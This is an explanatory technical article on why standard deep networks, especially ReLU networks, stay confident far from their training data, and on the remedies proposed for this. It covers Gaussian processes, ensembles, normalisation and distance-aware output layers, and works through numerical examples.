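# Distance awareness in deep networks: why standard architectures are confident far from their training data, and the designs proposed to correct it

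## What does it mean for a classifier to know how far an input is from its training data?

A distance-aware model becomes less certain as its input moves away from its training examples. Standard neural networks lack this property. When classifying images or sentences, they can assign a probability of nearly 1 to one class even if the input is unlike anything in their training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a chatbot built for weather enquiries, whose users may type sentences that fit none of its categories. If its classifier is confident about every sentence, the chatbot cannot use that confidence to decide when not to answer.

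### From input to confidence

A neural classifier works in two stages. Its hidden layers turn the input x (say, the pixel values of a photograph) into a vector of numbers h(x), the features. An output layer then computes from the features one raw score for each class, called a logit. In the standard design each logit is a weighted sum of the features. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into class probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them:

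pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest of these probabilities is the model's confidence. Logits of 4 and 1 give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and so do logits of 104 and 101, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The probabilities of the model's classes always add up to 1, so the model cannot assign any probability to "none of these". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, imagine a classifier of cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. The classifier has to divide its probability between cat and dog, and it may strongly favour one if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

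The aeroplane is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input because it comes from a different source than the training data. Inputs from the same source are in-distribution. Researchers grade OOD test data by how closely they resemble the training data. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the photographs in CIFAR-100 are near-OOD because they have the same format and similar subjects but different classes. Photographs of street numbers are far-OOD.

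Calibration, a common yardstick in this field, is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. For example, a calibrated model correctly classifies 80 per cent of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A low ECE is limited evidence of a model's quality because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a predictor can be perfectly calibrated even if it ignores its input and always predicts the overall frequency of each class.

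The other measure, AUROC, is the probability that an uncertainty score ranks a random OOD input as more uncertain than a random in-distribution one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so a model with a confidence of 0.999 on every OOD input and 0.9999 on every in-distribution one would have a perfect AUROC and still be badly overconfident on the OOD inputs.

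A classifier may give each of two classes a confidence of 0.5 for different reasons. The input may be a photograph so blurred that nobody could tell what it shows. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and which more data of the same sort would not remove. Or the model may have had too few examples of this kind of input, which is epistemic uncertainty and which more data would reduce. Distance awareness concerns the epistemic kind. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the input variables. Softmax confidence does not separate the two. Li and colleagues add that uncertainty about which label is right differs from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution.

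### Distance from the boundary and distance from the data

Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the training data form two round clusters. Class A is centred at (−5, 0) and class B at (5, 0), and each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. A linear classifier can separate them with the vertical line halfway between. That line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two classes get equal logits. Suppose also that, after training, B's logit minus A's equals the input's horizontal coordinate.

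The confidence at the centre of B is then 0.993. At (15, 0), ten units beyond that centre and far from any training example, it is 0.9999997. At (5, 100), a hundred units directly above the centre, it is still 0.993, because confidence here depends only on distance to the boundary, and moving parallel to the boundary doesn't change that distance. A model whose confidence fell with distance from the data would be unsure at both remote points.

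Deep networks have the same problem. Liu and colleagues explain that a standard output layer computes confidence from where the features lie relative to the decision boundaries, without accounting for where the training data lie. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) shows that the problem also occurs with a closed, curved boundary. The model is again uncertain in a band around the boundary and confident everywhere else, including at a distant test point.

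*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) proposes a replacement for softmax with separate terms for an input's distance to the decision boundary, which it calls magnitude, and its distance to the nearest training example. The second term multiplies the logits. It is zero once the nearest example is farther away than any distance found in the labelled data, so every class gets the same probability, however large the magnitude.

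### Which distance from the data?

"Distance from the training data" sounds like a single quantity, but the literature contains several. Liu and colleagues call a model distance aware if some summary u(x) of its predictions, such as their variance or entropy, satisfies

u(x) = v(d(x)), where d(x) is the average distance from x to the training data

and v is a monotonic function. The distance has to come from a "suitable" metric, and a good deal hangs on that word. For sentences they have in mind difference in meaning, and not the number of words one would have to change to turn one sentence into the other.

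Ataei and colleagues, who work on networks built from splines (smooth piecewise polynomials), instead require uncertainty to rise with the distance to the nearest training point, or in practice to the nearest point in a chosen subset of the training data. The two clusters show how much the choice of distance matters. The distances below follow from the geometry, and the last column gives typical values, assuming a hundred training points in each cluster.

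| Input | Average distance | Average squared distance | Distance to nearest training point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty midpoint (0, 0) | 5.1 | 27 | about 2.4 |
| Centre of class B (5, 0) | 5.7 | 52 | about 0.1 |
| Remote point (15, 0) | 15.0 | 252 | about 7.6 |

The centre of B is close to half of the data but ten units from the other half, and its average distance is larger than that of the midpoint between the clusters, where there are no data. By this measure, the gap between the classes is more familiar than the middle of either class. The midpoint is the most familiar input, because average distance is a convex function of position and the symmetry of the clusters puts its minimum exactly halfway between them.

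The table uses squared distances because the original version of the definition does, in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Squaring makes the problem worse. The average squared distance from an input to the data equals the squared distance from the input to the data's overall mean, plus a constant, so it ranks inputs only by their distance from that mean, regardless of whether the data form two clusters.

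The nearest-point definition puts the three inputs in the right order, but one stray or mislabelled training example is enough to make its whole neighbourhood count as familiar. Still, this definition is much closer to what people seem to want from distance awareness. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) informally describes the goal as variance that is smallest closest to the training data and increases from there. The averaged version is still in use. *ContraMap* (2026), a method for mapping a robot's surroundings, defines distance from the data as an expected distance. The definitions differ in the gaps between classes, but the choice makes little difference far outside all of the data, where every version grows without limit.

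### The Gaussian process as a reference model

There is a model that behaves as one would like in both places. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. To set one up, one chooses a prior mean, usually zero, and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The radial kernel, also known as the RBF or Gaussian kernel, depends only on the distance between them:

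k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ² is the prior variance and ℓ a length scale. Given N training inputs with observed values y, the prediction at a new input t is Gaussian, with

mean = kₜᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

variance = σ² − kₜᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ kₜ

where K is the N × N matrix of kernel values among the training inputs, kₜ lists the kernel values between t and each of them, I is the identity matrix and s² is the variance of the noise in the observations.

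As t moves away from the data, every entry of kₜ shrinks towards zero while everything else in the formulas stays fixed. The mean therefore returns to zero and the variance rises to σ², as if there had been no training data (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*).

With one noise-free training point, and σ and ℓ both equal to 1, the GP's variance at distance r from the point is 1 − exp(−r²). The variance is zero at the point itself, 0.63 one unit away, 0.98 two units away and 0.9999 three units away. In a classifier that uses GPs to produce its logits, all the logits far from the data have the same mean and the same variance. Averaging the class probabilities over the distribution of the logits makes them equal, so confidence is as low as it can be.

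On the two clusters, again with a length scale of 1, the GP's variance is low at the centre of B, much higher at the empty midpoint and practically at its prior value at (15, 0). This is the desired behaviour, but it does not fit the average-distance definition, which Liu and colleagues present the GP as the classic model for satisfying. The average distance is 5.1 at the midpoint, 5.7 at the centre of B and 15 at (15, 0), so the variance falls and then rises as average distance increases, and is not a monotonic function of it. The fault is surely in the definition. Their claim about the GP does hold for an input that moves away from all of the data at once.

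Ataei and colleagues measured how often models satisfy the nearest-point version. They draw random test points and count how often uncertainty rises or stays the same when they step directly away from the nearest reference point. For a GP, this happened at 100 per cent of the points on a two-dimensional problem and at 99.55 per cent on face images reduced to 100 dimensions. For ensembles, which estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several separately trained networks, it happened at between 45 and 53 per cent, about chance level. The score reflects only the direction in which uncertainty changes, not whether its size is sensible.

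The GP's variance levels off at σ² as the input moves away from the training data, but its prediction error may keep growing. Nemani and colleagues raise this point about regression, the prediction of a numerical quantity. It matters less in classification, where uncertainty has a maximum, reached when all classes are equally probable.

### Why a plain GP is not enough

Since GPs behave so well, one could run one directly on the raw pixels, but the usual objection is that this takes too much computation. The formulas require solving a linear system with the N × N matrix K, which takes time proportional to N³ and memory proportional to N², so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. Many people long believed that exact GPs could not go much beyond 10,000 points. The objection is now somewhat weaker, because Noack, Risser and colleagues (2025), in *gp2Scale*, ran exact GPs on more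 than ten million points. They used distributed computing and kernels that return exactly zero for many pairs of inputs, which leaves most of the matrix empty.

Accuracy is the more serious problem. *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (2020) reports results for kernel ridge regression, whose predictions have the same form as a GP's mean, with a Gaussian kernel. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it classified 98.8 per cent of the test images correctly, against 99.2 per cent for an early neural network. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 57.4 per cent, against 92.5 per cent for ResNet32, an ordinary convolutional network. The solution was exact, so approximation cannot explain the gap. *Convolutional Gaussian Processes* (van der Wilk, Rasmussen and Hensman, 2017) had reported similar results for an approximate GP. Its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 48.6 per cent with the radial kernel and 35.4 per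 cent with a kernel that compares small patches of the images.

That improvement suggests that the metric is the problem. Shifting a photograph of a cat a few pixels to the left may change nearly every pixel value, but the photograph still shows the same cat. A GP on raw pixels meets the definition of distance awareness, but the distance it uses has little to do with what the pictures show. Liu and colleagues make the more general point that common kernels cannot adapt to the underlying structure of high-dimensional data.

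Neural networks are good at finding that structure, so most of the proposed remedies keep the hidden layers and measure distance between features instead of pixels. These remedies need features that preserve the distances that matter, so that an input unlike the training data also gets unusual features. They also need an output layer that uses those distances when it computes confidence.

A classifier needs both hidden layers that preserve distances between inputs and an output layer that accounts for distance from the training data, as Liu and colleagues show on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes. When they constrained the hidden layers to preserve distances but kept the standard output layer, the network remained confident far from the data. When they used a Gaussian process as the output layer but left the hidden layers unconstrained, the network remained confident in places,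 especially near the out-of-distribution examples, because the hidden layers had mapped them close to the training data. Confidence fell with distance from the crescents only when they made both changes.

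## Why does a ReLU network grow more confident the farther an input lies from its data?

Researchers knew that neural networks could be confident about meaningless inputs several years before anyone proved why. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) bred images with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps those that a network classifies most confidently. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the algorithm took fewer than 50 generations to produce images for every digit that looked like static to a person but that the network classified with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, were harder to fool. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, the median confidence across the classes was only 22 per cent after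 20,000 generations, although the images for 45 classes reached 99 per cent. When it used an encoding that favours symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88 per cent after 5,000 generations.

Their leading hypothesis was that a classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, so a class's region can be far larger than the area its training examples occupy. An image deep inside that region can get high confidence without resembling anything in the class. Even after 15 rounds of retraining the digit network with the fooling images as an extra class, the evolutionary search still found new images with a confidence of 99.99 per cent. Retraining worked much better on ImageNet, where the median confidence fell from 88 to 12 per cent.

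Researchers soon found such inputs without searching. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to a digit classifier built from maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several linear functions of its input. The classifier gave some digit a probability above 0.5 on 98.35 per cent of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8 per cent on those. They also gave most of the explanation, which is that linear models make more extreme predictions far from their data than near it, and deep networks are close to linear over long stretches. When they changed a picture of a digit steadily in one direction in input space, the logits followed straight lines with a few bends.

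### The theorem and its proof

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for ReLU networks, the most common kind. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, maps a number t to max(0, t), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector of offsets and applies the ReLU to every entry of the result.

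For any given input, each hidden unit is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the ReLUs only multiply some entries by 1 and others by 0. The whole network is then a chain of matrix multiplications and additions, which collapses into a single affine map:

f(x) = Vx + a

Here f(x) is the vector of logits, V is a matrix with one row for each class, and both V and the vector a depend on the pattern. The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a convex region with flat faces, because each unit restricts them to one side of a hyperplane. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

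Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a ray from the origin. The theorem shows that if no region's V has two identical rows, then for almost every x, the probability of one class tends to 1 as α grows.

The proof first shows that the ray eventually enters one region and stays there. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must enter a last one, which extends to infinity.

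In that last region the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. Each logit changes linearly with α, at the rate vₖ·x. Since the rows differ, two classes can have the same rate only if x lies on a particular hyperplane. There are finitely many such hyperplanes and together they have zero volume, which is why the theorem says "almost every". For all other inputs, one class m has a strictly higher rate than the rest, and its probability is

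pₘ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(vₘ − vₗ)·x + aₗ − aₘ)), where the sum runs over the other classes l

Every exponent goes to minus infinity as α grows, so the sum goes to zero and the probability to 1.

The formula also shows that pₘ always rises within the last region. Before the ray reaches that region, confidence can rise or fall. The ray may cross a decision boundary, so the class predicted at infinity may differ from the one predicted at the start. The theorem does not specify how far away the last region begins.

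Hein and colleagues took 10,000 images of random noise and found the smallest factor by which they had to multiply each one for the network's confidence to reach 99.9 per cent. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for street numbers. They always found such a factor, even for networks trained to be unsure about noise images. The scaled inputs are no longer valid images, because their pixel values exceed the permitted range.

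### What the theorem needs

The theorem also covers networks with convolutions, pooling, skip connections and batch normalisation, because its proof uses only the fact that the network is affine on each of finitely many convex regions. A convolution computes weighted sums of neighbouring values, so it is multiplication by a matrix in which many entries are zero and others repeat. Average pooling is also a weighted sum. Max pooling outputs the largest of several values, which is affine while the same value remains the largest, so it only divides the regions into smaller ones. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, and the sum of two affine maps is affine. After training, batch normalisation multiplies by stored constants and adds others, which is also affine.

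The ray doesn't have to start at the origin. A ray that leaves a training example in direction u also ends in a single region, where the logits grow at the rates vₖ·u. In the earlier example with two clusters, straight up is an exceptional direction because it runs parallel to the decision boundary. Any tilt to either side makes the confidence tend to 1 for one class or the other.

The condition about identical rows looks technical, but it excludes something that would be useful. If two leading classes had identical rows in an outer region, their logits would keep a constant difference there and the confidence would not tend to 1. With identical rows for all classes, the output would be constant. ReLU networks of this kind exist. Three hidden units are enough to compute

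max(0, x + 1) − 2 max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

which is a triangular bump of height 1 at x = 0 and exactly zero outside the interval from −1 to 1. A two-class network with this logit difference has a confidence of 0.5 everywhere outside the interval. On the right, however, this depends on the exact cancellation 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. If training left one of these weights off by 0.001, the confidence would again tend to 1.

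To the left of the bump, all three units are off, so no cancellation is needed. Small networks can end up with every unit off on one side by accident. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained 15 networks with one hidden layer to reproduce the function x², using a smooth relative of the ReLU. In one network, every input weight came out positive, so all the units switched off as x went to minus infinity and the output returned to a constant. That network had the worst fit of those with the same width.

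Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained classifier having identical rows unless its output is constant anyway, and they know of no way to make training produce such rows. They conclude that only a change of architecture can solve the problem. This is slightly too strong, because the bump shows that suitable weights exist. But ordinary training does not favor them, because the loss depends only on outputs at the training examples.

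### An example with two hidden units

Suppose inputs are single numbers, with class A around −1 and class B around 1, and a network has two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The logit of B is the first unit minus the second, which equals x, and the logit of A is −x, so B's logit minus A's is 2x. The network has two regions, the positive and the negative numbers, and both extend to infinity.

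For positive x, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)). This is 0.88 at x = 1, in the middle of class B, and 0.9975 at x = 3, where there are no data. At x = 10, it is about two billionths below 1.

A common remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a fixed number T before the softmax. With T = 10, the confidence is 0.88 at x = 10, 0.9975 at x = 30, and within a few billionths of 1 at x = 100. Dividing by T stretches the confidence curve horizontally by a factor of T but doesn't change its limit of 1. It also lowers the confidence at x = 1, where the network has data, to 0.55. With two classes, it preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows on a two-dimensional toy problem that a network with a well-chosen temperature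 is still overconfident far from its data.

The table gives the confidence of this network and three variants, two of which replace one part of the network.

| Variant | Logit difference for x > 0 | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU units | 2x | 0.88 | 0.9975 | 0.999999998 | 1 |
| ReLU units, temperature 10 | 0.2x | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 1 |
| One tanh unit | 2.63 tanh(x) | 0.88 | 0.932 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
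| ReLU units, features scaled to length 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The published theorem covers the limits in the first two rows. The other two follow from putting the logit difference into the softmax.

### Other activation functions

Tanh, an older activation function, levels off at 1 for large positive inputs and at −1 for large negative ones. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) prove in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that the output of a tanh network along any ray tends to a constant that depends only on the ray's direction, while the output of a ReLU network tends to a linear function.

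Their theorems are about outputs rather than confidence, but they imply that a classifier's confidence tends to a limit below 1, because its logits have finite limits. That limit depends on the network's weights. In the table, the weight is 2.63, chosen to match the ReLU network's confidence at x = 1, and the limit is 0.933. With a weight of 10, the limit would be 0.99995. In both cases, the network is more confident infinitely far from its data than in the middle of class B.

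In a regression experiment by Rocha and colleagues, the level of such a plateau had little to do with the data. They trained a network of sigmoid units, which also level off on both sides, to reproduce x² for inputs between −3 and 3. The function equals 9 at both ends of this range, but outside it the network's output levelled off near 20 on one side and near 23 on the other.

Many current networks use GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU that multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. One GELU unit grows linearly on one side and tends to zero on the other. Rocha and colleagues found that 14 of their 15 networks diverged on both sides, because a trained network usually contains units of both orientations. In one network with 64 hidden units, the 34 units with positive input weights produced a slope of 5.50 on the right, and the 30 with negative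 weights produced a slope of −5.93 on the left.

Published work implies that the theorem extends to GELU classifiers. Ziyin and colleagues point out that their proof for ReLU uses only the activation function's behaviour at large inputs, and they name Swish, another smooth variant, as a case it covers. GELU qualifies too, since the difference between xΦ(x) and max(0, x) tends to 0 as x goes to plus or minus infinity. The logits of a GELU classifier therefore approach straight lines along every ray, and its confidence tends to 1 whenever one class's line has the largest slope. Rocha and colleagues are right that the behaviour of one unit is a poor guide to that of a network, and measurements like theirs are needed to learn which slopes training produces. In the example with two hidden units, replacing ReLU with GELU changes nothing, because xΦ(x) + xΦ(−x) = x.

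### Normalisation

If the network instead keeps its ReLUs but rescales the features to a fixed length before the output layer, the logits tend to constants that depend only on the direction of the ray. In the last region of a ray, the features have the form αp + q, with p and q fixed. As α grows, their direction tends to that of p, and rescaling removes their length. In the example, the features of positive inputs vary with distance only in their length, so rescaling turns them all into (1, 0), and the confidence is 0.88 at both x = 0.001 and x = 1,000.

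Layer normalisation, which is common in language models, does nearly this. It shifts and rescales the features to have mean zero and mean square 1, so a vector of m features has length √m. The difference between two logits is then at most √m times the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, plus a constant for the offsets. This keeps the confidence below 1 at every input, but the limit can be very close to 1. With 512 features and a weight difference of length 1, the bound on the logit difference is about 22.6, which allows a two-class network a confidence within a billionth of 1.

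The bound just derived applies to a network with fixed weights and normalised final features. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove a bound for trained networks with normalisation at any layer. They consider infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence by gradient descent on squared error, and they average the output over random starting weights. With at least one layer normalisation, this average stays within a finite bound at all inputs for any training set, but without one it grows without limit for some training sets. They saw the same contrast in networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, where the position of the normalisation made little difference.

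Their guarantee depends on the training process as well as the architecture. They also show that networks with layer normalisation can have many weight settings that fit the training data equally well, with no common bound on their outputs. The theorem is about squared error, so it does not directly cover a softmax classifier trained in the usual way. These limits hardly matter for distance awareness, because a network with bounded outputs can still be confident far from its training data.

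### Why averaging several networks need not help

One response is to average the class probabilities of an ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout instead runs one network several times, with a different random set of units switched off each time. The hope in both cases is that the predictions agree near the data and disagree elsewhere.

Far along a ray, however, each ReLU network in the ensemble is almost certain of some class, so averaging their predictions amounts to taking a vote. If five networks all favour class B, the averaged confidence tends to 1, and if they split three to two, it tends to 0.6. Liu and colleagues warn about the unanimous case, in which an ensemble inherits the high confidence its members share. A split vote signals uncertainty, so ensembles can help in some directions. But the votes stop changing once every network has reached its last region, and after that the ensemble's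 uncertainty does not rise with distance.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, prove a general version of this for four measures of uncertainty: the highest class probability, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the mutual information. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, and it is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty. It is zero, its lowest possible value, when all the networks are certain of the same class, however far the input is from the training data.

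Their theorem covers the case where one coordinate of the input is multiplied by a growing factor and the others stay fixed, as when one measurement in a patient's record becomes extreme. It assumes that every network is a ReLU network and that none has a zero in its matrix V for the region where the input ends up. Each of the four measures then converges to a fixed value. To get the stronger conclusion that a single network becomes certain of one class, they also assume that every class has a different entry in the column of V for the growing coordinate.

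The convergence holds even without the assumption about zeros, because the logits along any ray eventually become straight lines, and the softmax of straight lines always has a limit. Ulmer and Cinà need the assumption for the stronger claim that the gradient of the probabilities vanishes, so that small changes in the other coordinates stop mattering too. But the assumption is not quite enough for that. For example, if two classes have logits x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, no entry of V is zero, but the logits differ by 2x₂. The confidence therefore never depends on x₁, and it remains sensitive to x₂ however large x₁ becomes. Excluding ties between the leading classes repairs the claim.

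Ulmer and Cinà illustrate the theorem with two crescent-shaped classes. Single networks, dropout and ordinary ensembles all produced open-ended regions of constant uncertainty that stretched away from the data, except along decision boundaries. An anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ, showed less of this pattern. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the final level of uncertainty depends on such diversity. Ataei and colleagues saw an ensemble's uncertainty rise with distance on about half of the steps, which is about what one would expect from a measure that has stopped responding to distance.

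Separately trained networks can agree on strange inputs. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to fool one digit network, then showed them to another that differed only in its random starting weights. The second network gave the same label to 46 per cent of the images, and for 27 per cent of the images both networks had a confidence above 99 per cent. They then evolved images against the average of three ImageNet networks with different designs. After 4,000 generations, the average confidence was at least 90 per cent for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Because all these images were evolved to fool networks, the figures are weak evidence of how often an ensemble would fail on other inputs.

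Averaging over a continuous distribution of weights has a different effect from averaging a few networks. If the last layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution, the spread of the logit grows in proportion to distance, as its mean does, and Kristiadi and colleagues prove that this keeps a two-class network's confidence below a limit smaller than 1. That limit may still be high. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) traces the remaining overconfidence to the variance of the output, which grows only with the square of the distance.

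## What happens at the edge of the training data, and with bounded inputs such as images?

The theorem about ReLU networks describes inputs that grow without limit, whereas pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so any two of these images are at most √3072, or about 55, apart. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that a network cannot reach arbitrarily high confidence on bounded inputs. The logits of a given network then have a maximum, but the resulting limit on confidence may be within a billionth of 1. Nguyen and colleagues' digit classifier labelled static as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence, and the pixel values of those images were all within the valid range. Other results are needed to describe confidence between the edge of the data and infinity, and at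 first sight they disagree.

### The last kinks near the edge

Suppose inputs are single numbers, with class A to the left of zero, class B to the right, and training examples spread evenly between −3 and 3. A ReLU network has learned the following difference between B's logit and A's:

f(x) = x + w max(0, x − 2.9)

The second term is a hidden unit that switches on at 2.9, with output weight w. Only one training example in sixty lies beyond that point, but w determines the slope from there to infinity.

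| Weight w | Prediction at x = 3 | Prediction at x = 10 | Prediction at infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B, 0.953 | B, 0.99995 | B, 1 |
| −1 | B, 0.948 | B, 0.948 | B, 0.948 |
| −2 | B, 0.943 | A, 0.985 | A, 1 |

The three networks are almost identical on the training data. Even for an example at the edge, the loss is 0.049 with w = 0 and 0.059 with w = −2. Training also has little effect on w, because an example's effect on an output weight is proportional to the output that the weight multiplies. At x = 3 the late unit outputs 0.1 and the main term outputs 3, so the example's effect on the main term's weight is thirty times as large.

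*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares two models of a sine curve with indistinguishable training loss. One receives the input x and the other receives the pair (sin x, cos x). Every pair lies on the same circle as the training data, so the second model only has to interpolate. The paper proves that when noise dominates, no test on in-distribution data can tell such models apart.

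More data from the same range would not much improve predictions outside it. Rocha and colleagues trained networks of twelve ReLU units to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. When they raised the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly moved the kinks to better places inside the range. Outside the range, there are no data to determine where kinks should go. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so a network that matches the curve at that point continues as 6x − 9 and outputs 27 at x = 6, where the correct value is 36.

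The output of a trained ReLU network becomes nearly linear along rays from the origin just outside the training range. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, fitted lines to the outputs in this region. The coefficient of determination, R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, always exceeded 0.99 across various network depths, widths and training settings.

The finite number of linear regions implies only that the output eventually becomes linear, but they also prove a rate. The slope at distance t along a direction v comes within ε of a constant βᵥ once t is of order 1/ε, so going ten times as far cuts the bound on the deviation to a tenth. A rough count suggests why. A hidden unit with input weights u and offset b switches on or off at t = −b/(u·v). For it to switch beyond distance t, |u·v| must be less than |b|/t, and the share of randomly drawn units that meet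 this condition shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

The theorem assumes a network with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime, the infinite-width setting that Ziomek and colleagues' bound also assumes. Neither result directly covers softmax classifiers. Xu and colleagues also prove that such a network, given enough data, recovers a linear target exactly if the data cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when the training data covered only some directions.

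On ordinary data, networks that continue a trend beyond their training range can become much less accurate. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. On small proteins, R² was about 0.6 with or without layer normalisation. On large proteins, it was 0.50 with a single layer normalisation and 0.31 without any, and the network without it made more extreme predictions.

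### Skip connections carry the input forward

Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which use a skip connection to compute x + g(x). Suppose g is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies every distance by at most some α below 1. The triangle inequality then gives

‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≥ (1 − α) ‖x − x′‖

Liu and colleagues apply this block by block. After n blocks of equal dimension, the distance between two feature vectors is between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ times the distance between the inputs. With ten blocks and α = 0.1, the factors are 0.35 and 2.6. So if x moves off to infinity while x′ stays at a training example, the features of x must also move off to infinity.

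Distance-aware output layers need hidden layers that preserve distances, but a linear output layer turns growing features into growing logit differences, except where the features move parallel to a decision boundary. Take the single block x + 0.5 tanh(x), which stretches distances by a factor between 1 and 1.5, and let the logit difference be 1.45 times its output. The confidence is 0.88 at x = 1, 0.994 at x = 3 and 0.9999998 at x = 10. In the earlier example, which used a tanh unit without a skip connection, confidence levelled off at 0.933. Here the skip connection lets the logit difference grow without limit, so confidence keeps rising with distance even though the block nearly preserves distances. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues' network for the two crescents stayed confident far from its data when they constrained only the hidden layers.

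### Reversion to a constant prediction

An unfamiliar photograph has the same range of pixel values as a familiar one. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs of this kind became more unusual, the network's outputs tended to move towards a single constant prediction. This is nearly the opposite of high confidence far from the training data. The prediction was often close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the fixed output with the lowest average loss on the training data. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, this is the list of class frequencies, so with ten equally common classes its confidence is 0.1.

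They used eight datasets. They trained some classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted versions of its images, and trained others on ImageNet photographs and tested them on sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes. They also tested on skin images from patients in other countries, blurred faces, and Amazon reviews by other customers. For the reviews, they kept only misclassified test examples, which probably favours their hypothesis because mistakes tend to come with lower confidence.

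To measure how unusual a test set of images was, Kang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate it from the training set, using features from another network. The OOD score is the average probability the classifier assigns to test images being from the test set. It is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when they are perfectly distinguishable. The score measures how easily the sets can be told apart, which is only loosely a distance. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a test set drawn from one unusual part of the training data would also score high. And because the score cannot exceed 1, it cannot distinguish a test set that is far from the training data from one that is much farther.

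Under three loss functions, the average output moved closer to the constant prediction as the score rose. Some of the models predicted the mean and variance of a number, and their predicted variance rose as the inputs became more unusual. The constant solution requires this rise, so shrinking outputs alone do not explain the results.

Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the later layers. A trained weight matrix responds mainly to a small set of directions, and the features of training images lie largely along them. More of an unusual image's features lie outside these directions, so the multiplication shrinks them more, and the shrinkage builds up from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the offsets, which do not depend on the input. When they set a late layer's feature vector to zero, the network's output was close to the optimal constant solution. They saw the same shrinkage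 in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in small networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

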